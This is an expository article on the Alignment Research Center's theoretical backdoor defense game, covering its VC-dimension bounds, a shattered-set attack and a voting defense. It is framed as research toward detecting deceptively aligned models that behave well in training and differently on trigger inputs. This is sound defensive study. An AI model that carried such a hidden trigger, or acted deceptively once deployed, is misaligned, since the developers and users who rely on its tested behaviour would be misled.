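# The Alignment Research Center's backdoor defense game and its link to VC dimension

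## The rules of the game, tested on a class of very simple functions

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that leaves the model's behavior almost the same on ordinary inputs but alters it on special inputs called triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier will pass the bank's tests on held-out data, but the firm may have built in a mechanism by which a tiny change to an application, such as in the least significant bits of the requested amount, always produces an approval. The firm could then sell that knowledge to applicants. For a language model, the trigger might be a secret password, as in an example from *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024).

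The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization in Berkeley, California, studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, ARC's Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2024) set up a game between an attacker, who plants a backdoor in a function, and a defender, who has to recognize the trigger. They proved that with unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on the VC dimension, a number that also governs how many examples it takes to learn a function. The game is a piece of learning theory, but ARC's motive was an analogy with deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly later.

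A defender could look for a backdoor by examining only the model, before deploying it. ARC calls this static detection. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even given the full weights and training data.

ARC therefore studies runtime detection, in which the defender waits until an input arrives and judges whether it triggers a backdoor. This is easier than static inspection in that the attacker has to present the trigger in order to use it, so the defender doesn't have to search for it. A static inspector may have to search all possible inputs, and there are 2ⁿ of them if the inputs are strings of n bits. Runtime detection is also enough for many purposes, since a defender that recognizes a trigger can refuse to act on it. Christiano and colleagues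 liken this to a chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished with it, and they limit the claim to settings in which the attacker can tamper only once.

Goldwasser and colleagues had already offered a defense for this later stage that runs the model on copies of the input with random noise added. The defender must know roughly how far a trigger can lie from the ordinary input it came from, and the model must be smooth in a certain sense. ARC's game specifies only a set of functions, with no notion of distance between inputs and no smoothness condition.

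### Functions that mark a single string

That set is the function class, F. Each function in it takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1, and both the original function and the backdoored one must come from F. (The paper calls F a "representation class" because each function also has a description, a bit string that specifies it.) Real models output more than one bit, but Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defends the simplification on the grounds that a model's output can be read one bit at a time.

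Christiano and colleagues use a very small class of functions as an example, and it is good for trying out the rules. The class has one function for each string. That function outputs 1 on the string, called its marked string, and 0 on all others. With n = 10, there are 1,024 strings and therefore 1,024 functions.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of k inputs if its functions produce all 2ᵏ possible patterns of 0s and 1s on that set. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The one-string class shatters any single input, since the function that marks that input gives 1 and every other function gives 0. On a pair of inputs, the class produces the patterns 00, 01 and 10, but not 11, which would require a function with two marked strings. The class therefore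 shatters no pair, and d = 1 however long the strings are.

The number of functions in this class is a poor guide to its VC dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a class of N functions cannot shatter more than log₂ N inputs, because each pattern of outputs on those inputs requires a different function. For 1,024 functions that limit is 10, far above the true value. At the other extreme, the class of all functions on ten-bit strings shatters all 1,024 inputs, so its VC dimension is 1,024.

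VC dimension is linked to learning through the model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution, each labeled with the value of an unknown function in the class, and has to produce a hypothesis about that function. With high probability over the draw of the examples, the hypothesis must disagree with the true function on only a small fraction of inputs from the same distribution. The learner must do this for every distribution and every function in the class. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that such a learner exists exactly when the VC dimension, d, is finite. The number of examples it needs for a given accuracy and confidence grows roughly in proportion to d.

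The one-string class is easy to learn, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set a close variant as an exercise. The learner draws m examples. If one of them has the label 1, it is the marked string, and this determines the function exactly. If none does, the learner outputs "0 everywhere", which is wrong only on the marked string. (That hypothesis lies outside the class, but the definition ARC uses allows this.) The error exceeds a permitted level of, say, 1% only if the marked string has a probability above 1% and does not appear in the m draws. The chance of that is below 0.99ᵐ, which drops under 5% at m = 299. So 299 examples are enough for 1% error with 95% confidence, whatever the length of the strings.

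### The moves

The defender uses a detection strategy, an algorithm that takes a function and one input and answers "accept" or "reject". The attacker knows this algorithm in advance. The game then proceeds as follows (Christiano and colleagues, Definition 3.1).

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
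3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives. On heads it is f with a fresh random input x from D. On tails it is f* with the trigger x*.

The attacker cannot choose just any f*. A backdoored function is ε-valid if it meets two conditions:

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The backdoored function must differ from the original on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. A small ε helps the defender by limiting which functions the attacker can choose.

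On heads, the defender wins by accepting. On tails, it wins by rejecting, and it wins with either answer if f* is not ε-valid, so the attacker gains nothing by breaking the limit. The defender receives the given function's full description, the input, the function's value on that input, the numbers ε and δ, and random inputs from D labeled with the function's values. A defender given the backdoored function f* never sees f, and its samples are labeled by f*.

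A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The strategy must handle the worst D, the worst f and, for each trigger, the worst f*, but its probability of winning is averaged over triggers.

The defender can always win half the time by ignoring everything it is given and tossing its own coin. Accepting everything does equally well, because the defender then wins every time the game's coin lands heads and loses every time it lands tails. A confidence of 1/2 is therefore no better than guessing, and an attacker that holds the defender to it has effectively won.

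Apart from the random trigger, these rules favor the attacker. Much earlier work on backdoors concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker adds bad examples to the training data and leaves the rest to ordinary training. ARC's attacker chooses the finished function directly, and this difference matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker working only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a trigger condition that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. A training procedure that installs the condition from labeled examples has learned it, so a defender with as many labeled examples can rerun the procedure and learn it too. Kaneko notes that this argument does not apply to an attacker that chooses the function itself.

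### Three orders of play on ten-bit strings

When n = 10 and D is uniform, each of the 1,024 strings has the same probability. Any two different functions in the one-string class disagree on exactly two inputs, their two marked strings, which make up 2/1,024, or 1/512, of all inputs. If ε is below 1/512, the attacker has no valid backdoor, and a defender that accepts everything always wins. If ε is 1/512 or more, every function in the class is close enough to f, and the only remaining condition is that f* must differ from f on the trigger.

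Suppose first that the attacker may also choose the trigger x*. It picks two different random strings, a and b, and uses a as the trigger. It chooses f to output 1 only on a, and f* to output 1 only on b. On tails, the defender receives f* and the input a, on which f* outputs 0. On heads, it receives f and a random input, on which f also outputs 0 unless the input happens to be a. Either way, the defender almost certainly sees a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, along with an unrelated input. The labeled samples don't help because the defender already has a complete description of the function that labels them.

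There is one small giveaway. An output of 1 can occur only on heads, with probability 1/1,024. The defender's best policy is to accept in that case and reject otherwise, which wins every time on tails and one time in 1,024 on heads:

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1,024 = ½ + 1/2,048 ≈ 0.5005.

This is an average over the attacker's random choices of a and b. Any detection strategy therefore does no better than this average against at least one pair of strings, and an attacker that knows the strategy can look for that pair.

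**The trigger is random, but the attacker picks f afterwards.** Drawing the trigger at random, instead of letting the attacker choose it, does not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues show this with an example they title "existing backdoor removal". First, x* is drawn uniformly at random. The attacker then chooses f to mark x*, draws a second random string x′, and chooses f* to mark x′. In the rare case that x′ equals x*, the attacker keeps f* and has f mark a different random string instead.

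The backdoor is valid. The two functions mark different strings, so they disagree on 1/512 of inputs, and x* is one of those inputs. In the usual case, f outputs 1 on x* and f* outputs 0. In the rare case, the outputs are reversed.

Now compare what the defender can receive. On tails it gets a function that marks x′, together with the input x*, and these are two independent uniform strings. On heads it gets f with a fresh random input. The string that f marks is also uniform, by symmetry, and the fresh input has nothing to do with it, so this too is a pair of independent uniform strings. All 1,024² combinations are equally likely on either side of the coin. Let p be the probability that a given strategy accepts such a pair. It wins with probability p on heads and 1 − p on tails, which averages to ½ whatever p is. So once ε reaches 1/512, no detection strategy wins more than half the time,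 even with unlimited computing power. (The provision for x′ = x* is what removes the giveaway of 1/2,048. An attacker with a free choice of trigger could draw x* at random, copy this recipe, and remove it as well.)

Under the game's rules (Definition 3.1), the attacker must choose f before the trigger x* is drawn at random. Suppose f marks the string a. With probability 1,023/1,024, x* differs from a, so f outputs 0 on x* and f* must output 1 there. The only function in the class that does this is the one that marks x*, so the attacker must choose it as f*. If the coin lands tails, the defender therefore receives f* together with x*, the string it marks.

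This suggests a simple rule, to reject exactly when the function outputs 1 on the input. It goes wrong in two cases. On heads, the random input may happen to be a, and the defender rejects an innocent pair. On tails, the trigger may happen to be a, in which case f* marks some other string, outputs 0 on the trigger and gets past. Each has probability 1/1,024 given the side on which the coin fell, so the defender wins with probability

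½ × (1 − 1/1,024) + ½ × (1 − 1/1,024) = 1 − 1/1,024 ≈ 0.999.

No other rule does better against an attacker that picks *a* at random. The marked string and the input match with probability 1/1,024 on heads and 1,023/1,024 on tails, and the pair carries no other information about the coin. The defender is therefore most likely to be right if it rejects when they match and accepts when they don't. With strings of length n, the defender wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises as n grows.

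The current rule relies on D being uniform, but the attacker can choose another distribution, such as one that puts half its weight on a. The function f would then output 1 on half of all ordinary inputs, and the defender would reject them all. To fix this, the defender can use the labeled samples to estimate how often the marked string of its function comes up. If the frequency is more than ε, the defender should accept, because a backdoor that put the mark there would make f* disagree with f too often to be valid. Otherwise, the defender should reject whenever the function outputs 1, as before. Both kinds of error are still possible, but each now requires a draw from D to land on a when a has probability at most ε. A defender that knew the frequencies exactly would therefore lose with probability at most ε, and estimating them from a large sample raises this bound only slightly.

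The defender almost always wins the real game because the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn. The second version differed only in letting the attacker choose f after the draw. In both, the trigger was uniformly random and the attacker chose f* last, with full knowledge of the trigger. An attacker that chooses f after the draw can make f output 1 at the trigger and f* output 0 there. Almost any function in the class outputs 0 on almost any input, so the 0 does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker that must choose f before the draw nearly always finds that f outputs 0 at the trigger, so f* has to output 1 there, which is rare enough on ordinary inputs to give the backdoor away. Christiano and colleagues call the timing of the draw, after f and before f*, the assumption that breaks the symmetry between the two functions. The class had VC dimension 1 in every version, and the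 change in the order of moves raised the defender's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1,023/1,024.

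## The theorem, and the attack that no defender can beat

The one-string class has VC dimension 1, and a defender facing it almost always wins. Richer classes give the attacker more room. How much more is the subject of Theorem 4.1 by Christiano and colleagues, which covers every function class. For a class of VC dimension d, the highest confidence that any detection strategy can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)) as d grows.

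The 1/2 is there because a defender can always toss a coin. The symbol Θ (theta) means that the quantity lies between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large, and these multiples are the same for every class. The proof shows that a good enough attacker makes the defender lose with probability at least (d − 1)ε/2, and that a good enough defender loses with probability at most 15dε, with both bounds capped at 1/2. For large d these bounds are a factor of 30 apart, and the theorem does not determine where the true value lies between them.

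The 15dε bound comes from a defense that relearns the function many times and takes a vote, and the (d − 1)ε/2 bound comes from an attack on a shattered set.

### The threshold at 1/d

Suppose that d grows with the length of the strings, as it does in most classes of interest. The theorem then implies that the defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when dε tends to 0, which means that ε has to shrink faster than 1/d. An attacker that may alter the function on one input in d can hide its backdoor completely. If ε = 0.1/d, the share of inputs that the attacker may alter goes to zero as d grows, but the attack still limits the defender's confidence to about 95% in every large class. If ε = 1/d², the product dε is 1/d, so the defender's confidence tends to 1.

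Learning theory helps explain why the threshold is there. A defender holding f* wants to know what f would have output on the given input. Its samples are labeled by f*, and up to a fraction ε of those labels differ from f's, so it can use about 1/ε samples before it should expect a misleading one. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that a learner needs at least on the order of d/e examples to reduce its error to e. By the standard upper bound, which Kaneko restates, this many is also enough, up to a logarithmic factor. With 1/ε examples, the error is therefore roughly dε, which is small only if ε is well below 1/d.

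According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so the threshold for a network with a million parameters would be roughly one input in a million. ARC also gives a reason to expect a deceptively aligned model to fall below the threshold. If the training set's size is proportional to the number of parameters, a model that departed from the intended behavior on much more than 1/d of inputs would do so often during training, and training would remove the behavior. The theorem would then favor the defender, provided that the other rules of the game also fit, especially the random trigger.

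### The attack on a shattered set

The attack is easy to picture if we change the one-string class so that each function marks any number of strings from zero to eleven, instead of exactly one. This class shatters every set of eleven inputs, because for any pattern there is a function that marks just the inputs where the pattern has a 1. It shatters no set of twelve, since that would take a function with twelve marks, so d = 11.

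The attacker starts from a shattered set S of d points. It sets one point, s, aside as a spare and uses the other d − 1 as targets. The attack then follows the order of the game.

1. The attacker builds the distribution D. Each target gets probability ε, or 1/(d − 1) if that is smaller. The spare point gets all the remaining probability, and inputs outside S get none.
2. The attacker picks f at random from a fixed list of functions that output 0 on s. The list has one function for each pattern of 0s and 1s on the targets, so it has 2^(d−1) entries.
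3. Chance draws the trigger x* from D. If x* is a target, the attacker chooses as f* the function on the list whose pattern differs from that of f at x* alone. If x* is the spare point, the attacker gives up and submits f unchanged.

With d = 11 and ε = 0.01, there are ten targets with probability 1% each, and the spare point has probability 90%. The list contains 1,024 functions, one for each subset of the ten targets, and none of them marks the spare point. Suppose f marks targets 2, 5 and 9. If the trigger is target 5, f* marks only 2 and 9. If the trigger is target 7, f* marks 2, 5, 7 and 9.

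When the trigger is a target, f* is ε-valid because it differs from f on the trigger, and the trigger has probability at most ε. (In other classes the two functions may also differ on inputs outside S, but D never produces those.) When the trigger is the spare point, f* equals f and is not valid, so the defender wins on tails whatever it answers.

Now put yourself in the defender's place, holding the function that marks targets 2 and 9, with target 5 as the input. There are two ways this could have come about. The attacker may have drawn this very function as f, after which the coin landed heads and target 5 came up as an ordinary input. Or the attacker may have drawn the function that marks 2, 5 and 9, target 5 came up as the trigger, and the coin landed tails. Each history has the same probability:

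½ × 1/1,024 × 1/100.

The same is true of every other function on the list and every other target. Flipping the value at one target pairs up the functions, so each possible f* comes from exactly one f. A uniformly random f therefore gives a uniformly random f*. When the input is a target, the defender can do no better than guess at random.

The attack depends on choosing f at random. If the attacker always started from the function with no marks, any mark would expose the backdoor. The values at different targets must also be unrelated across the list, because otherwise the defender might work out the original value at the trigger from the values elsewhere. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, faced the same problem in an attack on learning algorithms and also solved it by drawing the hidden quantity at each shattered point independently.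 An attacker that knows the detection strategy can replace the random draw with one well-chosen function from the list, as with the random pair of strings in the one-string class.

It remains to add up the cases. Let p be the total probability of the targets, which is (d − 1)ε or 1, whichever is smaller. With probability 1 − p the input is the spare point, and a defender that accepts there always wins. With probability p the input is a target, and the defender wins half the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore at most

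(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2 = max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).

The shattered-set attack works just as well against a defender with unlimited computing power, unlike the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. The defender may know D, the list and the whole plan of attack, and it may evaluate its function on every input. But it does not know the value of f at the trigger, and everything it has been given is equally consistent with a 0 and a 1.

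### What the spare point is for

In the main text of their paper, Christiano and colleagues sketch a simpler attack in which D is uniform over all of S, and they leave the spare point to the full proof in an appendix. The simpler attack fails when ε is small. With eleven points, each has probability 1/11, or about 9.1%, so a flip at any one of them changes the function on 9.1% of inputs, about nine times the limit when ε = 0.01. The attacker would then have no valid backdoor, and a defender that accepted everything would win every game. Spreading D over more points would lower the probability of each, but the class shatters no set of more than eleven.

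The spare point solves this by absorbing the excess probability, so that each target has a probability just low enough to flip. However, most triggers then land on the spare point, where the attack fails. The figures for d = 11 follow.

| ε | Probability of each target | Probability of the spare point | Defender wins at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 90% | 95% |
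| 0.05 | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0% | 50% |

At ε = 0.01 the defender wins the nine games in ten that fall on the spare point and half of the rest, which makes 95%. At ε = 0.1 the spare point has no probability left, every trigger is a target, and the defender can only guess. A larger ε gains the attacker nothing more. (Between 1/11 and 1/10 the uniform version is in fact slightly stronger. At ε = 0.095 it already holds the defender to 50%, while the version with a spare point allows 52.5%. A difference of this size disappears into the Θ.)

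Much of the attack's strength comes from the attacker's freedom to choose D. If D is instead uniform over all 1,024 ten-bit strings, the original function in the same class marks at most eleven of them. The rule from the one-string class, to reject whenever the function outputs 1, therefore still wins at least 1,013 games in 1,024, or 98.9%. This holds even at ε = 0.1, where the shattered-set attack would have reduced the defender to guessing. The Alignment Research Center calls the attacker's choice of D a worst-case assumption. The VC dimension measures how badly a defender can do under the least favorable distribution, and the defender may do far better under a particular one.

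### Classes of VC dimension 1

When d = 1, the shattered set has a single point. If that is the spare point, no targets remain, and the bound of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 becomes 1, which does not limit the defender. This is consistent with the defender's success with the one-string class. No attack could limit the defender for every class with d = 1. For example, the class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1" has VC dimension 1, but its two functions disagree everywhere, so the attacker has no valid backdoor for any ε below 1. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that d grow.

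The one-string class is not perfectly safe, however. An attack on it can be adapted from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), on which ARC modeled its voting defense. In that paper, the adversary replaces a fraction η of a learner's training examples to cause a mistake on one test input, which the adversary knows and the learner doesn't. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is Θ(dη), the same law with η in place of ε. The proof that no learner does better also uses one heavy point and d − 1 light ones with random labels. The adversary relabels every copy of the test input in the training data, which is within its budget at least half the time. ARC's attacker doesn't need to relabel training examples, because it changes the function directly.

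This law requires that some function in the class fit the labels exactly, which is always true in ARC's game. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that without this condition, poisoning can force extra error of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, when dη is 0.01, the extra error is around 0.1 instead of 0.01.

For d = 1, Hanneke and colleagues use two functions that agree on one input and disagree on another. Every class with at least three functions contains such a pair. In the backdoor game, the attacker can give probability 1 − ε to the input where the two agree, which serves as the spare point, and ε to the input where they disagree. The attacker then picks one of the two functions at random as f and switches to the other when the trigger allows it. The defender wins with probability at most 1 − ε/2, which is 99.5% for the one-string class at ε = 0.01.

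## The defense: relearn the function many times and take a vote

The shattered-set attack works because the defender cannot tell what the original function f would have output on the trigger. A defender that knew that output would win every time. The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′. On heads, f′ is f, so f′(x′) equals f(x′). On tails, f′ is f*, and a valid backdoor makes f′(x′) differ from f(x′). The defender therefore needs only a good guess at one bit, f(x′). It accepts if the guess matches f′(x′) and rejects otherwise.

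### Predicting one value from many others

A prediction strategy is an algorithm that receives random inputs labeled with a function's values and guesses the function's value on one more random input. Unlike a PAC learner, it doesn't have to produce a hypothesis that covers every input. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that for any class of VC dimension d and any positive integer m, some prediction strategy uses m − 1 labeled examples and errs with probability at most d/m. This holds for every distribution D and every function in the class. With d = 1,000 and 99,999 examples, the guess is wrong at most 1% of the time.

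Their strategy uses the one-inclusion graph, which Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein describe in detail in *Shifting, One-Inclusion Mistake Bounds and Tight Multiclass Expected Risk Bounds*. Each node of the graph is a pattern of 0s and 1s that the class produces on all m inputs, the m − 1 with labels and the one without. An edge joins two patterns if they differ at exactly one input. The known labels rule out all but one or two patterns. If one is left, it gives the answer. If two are left, they differ only at the unlabeled input, so an edge joins them and the strategy has to choose between them. It gives every edge a direction before it looks at any labels, and always chooses the pattern that the edge points to.

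The strategy makes a mistake only when the arrow it follows leads away from the true pattern. All m inputs are independent draws from D, so each is equally likely to be the unlabeled one. If at most k arrows leave the true pattern, at most k of the m positions lead to a mistake, and the error is at most k/m. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that one can always direct the edges so that at most d arrows leave any node, because the graph never has more than d times as many edges as nodes.

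On m different strings, the one-string class produces the all-0 pattern and the m patterns with a single 1. The graph is a star with the all-0 pattern at its center. If every arrow points to the center, one arrow leaves each outer node and none leaves the center. The strategy then guesses 0 whenever it has seen only 0s, and it errs only if the marked string is the unlabeled one, which has probability at most 1/m.

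No other strategy could do much better across all classes. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the d/m bound is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1.

### Why one prediction is not enough

On tails, the defender's samples are labeled by f*, but it needs to predict f. The d/m guarantee still applies if f and f* agree on all m − 1 samples. Each sample has a probability of at most ε of being an input that the attacker changed, so the chance that at least one is changed is at most (m − 1)ε. More samples improve the prediction but also make it more likely that f and f* disagree on one of them.

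A defender that makes a single prediction therefore loses with probability at most d/m on heads and at most d/m + (m − 1)ε on tails, which averages to

d/m + (m − 1)ε/2.

This is smallest when m is about √(2d/ε). The two terms are then roughly equal and add up to about √(2dε).

A single prediction is enough to give the threshold at 1/d, because its error bound, √(2dε), tends to zero exactly when dε does. But this bound shrinks much more slowly than the attacker's guarantee of (d − 1)ε/2. When ε falls by a factor of 100, the guarantee falls by a factor of about 100 and the bound by a factor of only 10.

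### The vote

Christiano and colleagues close this gap by repeating the prediction.

1. The defender sets m to the first whole number above 1/(5ε).
2. It draws m − 1 fresh samples and uses the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to predict the value at x′.
3. It repeats this r times, each time with new samples.
4. It rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accepts otherwise.

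(Finding good directions for the edges takes exponential time, which is no obstacle for a defender with unlimited computing power.)

On heads, the only source of wrong votes is ordinary prediction error. The expected share of wrong votes is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average a reaches a level t with probability at most a/t. So the probability that more than half the votes are wrong is at most 2d/m.

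On tails, a vote can go wrong for two reasons. The samples may include an input on which f and f* disagree, or the strategy may fail even though all its labels agree with f. If at least half the votes are wrong, then one of these reasons must account for at least a quarter of all votes. For prediction failures, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most 4d/m. For misleading samples, the choice of m keeps the chance of spoiling any one run at or below 1/5. The runs use independent samples, so Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value, applies. It bounds the chance that a quarter or more of the runs are spoiled by

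exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200).

With 4,000 runs, this is about two in a billion, and the defender can make it arbitrarily small by adding runs. The remaining term is the average of 2d/m and 4d/m, which is 3d/m. Since m exceeds 1/(5ε), the defender loses with probability less than 15dε.

The proof treats the two kinds of error differently because repetition helps against only one of them. Misleading samples vary from run to run, so over many runs they spoil close to the expected share, which is a minority. Prediction errors can all occur together, because every run makes a prediction for the same x′. Suppose f outputs 1 only on a single string, which has probability ε. A run of about 1/(5ε) samples misses this string about 82% of the time and then predicts 0. If the string comes up as x′ on heads, most votes are wrong no matter how many runs there are, so the defender relies on such inputs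 being rare.

This step of the proof needs a random trigger, because the bound of d/m holds for a new input drawn from D independently of f and of the samples. An attacker that could choose x* would choose an input on which most runs mispredict f. Most runs also mispredict f at x* if the attacker may pick f after seeing the trigger, as in "existing backdoor removal". In that case, f marks x* and f* marks some other string, so every run predicts 0 at x*. The given function also outputs 0 at x*, so the defender accepts. The argument about misleading samples holds for any trigger, because it uses only the limit of ε on how often f and f* differ.

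For a class with d = 1,000, the three bounds compare as follows.

| ε | One prediction loses at most | The vote loses at most | The attack makes any defender lose at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.5% | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.45% | 0.015% | 0.0005% |

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the single prediction works best with about 45,000 samples. The vote uses 200,000 samples per run, or 800 million over 4,000 runs. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the single prediction works best with about 450,000 samples, and the vote uses about 80 billion in total.

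Part of the 30-fold gap between the vote's bound and the attacker's comes from how the proof is built. If the defender let the chance of a spoiled run rise from 1/5 to just under 1/4, it could use runs of nearly 1/(4ε) samples. The constant would then fall from 15 to about 12, but the defender would need many more runs. When dε is above about 0.009, a single prediction has a better guarantee than the vote. At dε = 1/30, the bound for the vote is no better than a coin toss, while a single prediction loses at most about 26% of the time.

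### How far the parallel with learning goes

In the game, 1/ε plays the role that the number of examples plays in learning. At the d/m error rate, a learner needs on the order of 100d examples to reach an error of 1%. To lose at most 1% of the time, a defender needs ε to be at most 1/(1,500d). An ε that small allows runs of about 300d examples.

A learner controls that number, but the defender does not. A learner that wants a smaller error can collect more examples. The defender can also draw as many samples as it likes, but a set of many more than 1/ε samples will probably include a misleading one, and the shattered-set attack shows that no cleverer use of the samples avoids this limit. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a paper on watermarks and adversarial defenses, summarizes ARC's theorem as an equivalence between defendability and PAC learnability. Both do depend on the VC dimension,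 but a class that is easy to learn is still impossible to defend when the attacker's ε is large enough.

PAC learning also requires more of the learner, which must achieve a small error with high probability over the draw of the examples. In the game, the probability of winning is averaged over both the samples and the input, so the proof needs only an average error of d/m. Christiano and colleagues chose prediction strategies because a standard PAC learner would have introduced unnecessary logarithmic factors.

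The one-inclusion strategy can fail the stronger test. Given n examples, the best possible PAC learner has an error of order d/n + log(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion strategy always achieves this, but Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues disproved it in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022). They illustrate the proof with functions that mark at most one point, a close relative of the one-string class. They direct the edges in a permitted way that makes about one training sample in 2n bad, and after a bad sample the strategy errs half the time. The average error is still of order 1/n, but a learner that trains only once cannot recover from a bad sample. ARC's defender draws new samples for every run, so bad ones would spoil only a few votes.

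The proof would work with any strategy whose average error is of order d/m, not just the one-inclusion graph, though the constant would change. One much simpler option is to split the examples into three equal blocks, find for each block any function in the class that fits it, and let the three functions vote. Earlier work had shown that this rule's average error has the best possible order, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that the rule also meets the PAC standard.

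### From poisoned data to backdoored functions

ARC adapted the vote from Hanneke and colleagues' work on a poisoning problem, in which an adversary can replace ηn of the learner's n training examples. The learner splits the examples into about 7ηn blocks, makes a prediction from each and takes the majority. The adversary can affect at most ηn blocks, or about one in seven. Using the one-inclusion strategy on each block gives the optimal error, which is of order dη.

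Christiano and colleagues could not use this result directly, because their attacker changes the function rather than a list of examples. The number of misleading labels in the defender's samples is therefore random and not capped by a fixed budget, so the proof needs Hoeffding's inequality, whereas simple counting was enough for poisoning. However, the defender can keep drawing samples, while the learner has to divide a fixed supply. The defender also has to compare its prediction with f′(x′) to decide whether to accept the input, and it must avoid rejecting normal inputs when the coin lands heads.

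When no function in the class fits the labels exactly, the extra error from poisoning rises to about √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues explain the square root with a biased coin. A learner sees a record of earlier tosses, some falsified, and must predict the next one. If the coin always lands the same way, a few false entries do no harm. If it is nearly fair, a good learner must mostly predict 0 when the probability of a 1 is ½ − √η and mostly predict 1 when it is ½ + √η. Its predictions must change over that narrow range, so at some point a shift of η in the bias, which the adversary can fake, changes the prediction with probability of order √η.

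The learner must use randomness here. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an adversary can make any deterministic learner err about twice as often as the best function in the class, which is an error rate close to 1 for a nearly fair coin. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by picking a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training error grows. Their bound holds even if the adversary sees the learner's random bits in advance. The square root arises only in poisoning, so it does not weaken ARC's theorem.

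### One draw instead of many

Random choice with exponential weights also appears in an alternative defense that Christiano and colleagues give in an appendix. The vote uses f′ only to label samples and to supply the value at x′. The alternative looks at functions in the neighborhood of f′. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution P over the class, and reweights it so that a function h has probability proportional to

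P(h) × exp(−m|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs from D on which h and f′ differ. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution, with m as the inverse temperature. The defender draws one function h from it, accepts if h(x′) equals f′(x′), and rejects otherwise.

The method works because the distribution around f* is not very different from the one around f. If f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, no function's probability differs between the two distributions by more than a factor of exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, that factor is e², about 7.4, and this bound holds for any trigger. So if a function drawn from around f rarely disagrees with f at x*, a function drawn from around f* also rarely disagrees with f there. As in the vote, the trigger must be random to ensure that functions drawn from around f rarely disagree with f at x*.

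One example is the one-string class on ten-bit strings, with D and the prior both uniform, ε = 1/512 and m = 512. Every other function differs from f′ on 1/512 of inputs, so its weight is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times that of f′. There are 1,023 of these functions, so the draw returns f′ only about once in 377 times. On tails, f* almost always outputs 1 on the trigger and the drawn function almost always outputs 0, so the defender rejects. On heads, both usually output 0 and the defender accepts. The defender wins about 99.7% of games even against the best choice of f*, slightly below the 99.9% for the rule designed for this class.

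For a general class the choice of prior matters, since the attacker may pick an f to which a poor prior gives almost no weight. One prior that works draws m random inputs, picks uniformly among the patterns that the class produces on them, and takes any function with that pattern. For ε up to 1/(2d), the defender's confidence is then at least

1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))).

The threshold is still at 1/d, but the logarithm weakens the guarantee. Ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 7 for d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, and about 11.5 for ε = 10⁻⁸. A sharper analysis of the error around f would not remove it, because for some classes the error really is this large. In the Boltzmann distribution, disagreeing with an example lowers a function's weight but never rules the function out, as it would in ordinary learning, so the effect is much like learning from noisy examples.

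However, the defender needs only one draw, whereas the vote has to relearn the function a number of times that grows like log(1/(dε)). The defender can also check whether the method suits f′, the function it was given. If functions drawn from around f′ seldom disagree with f′ on random inputs, and mε is not large, then functions drawn from around f seldom disagree with f.

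## What the theorem leaves out: running time and triggers that are not random

The vote proves that a defense exists, but it takes exponential time, so no computer could finish running it on a large class. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study detection strategies that must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n.

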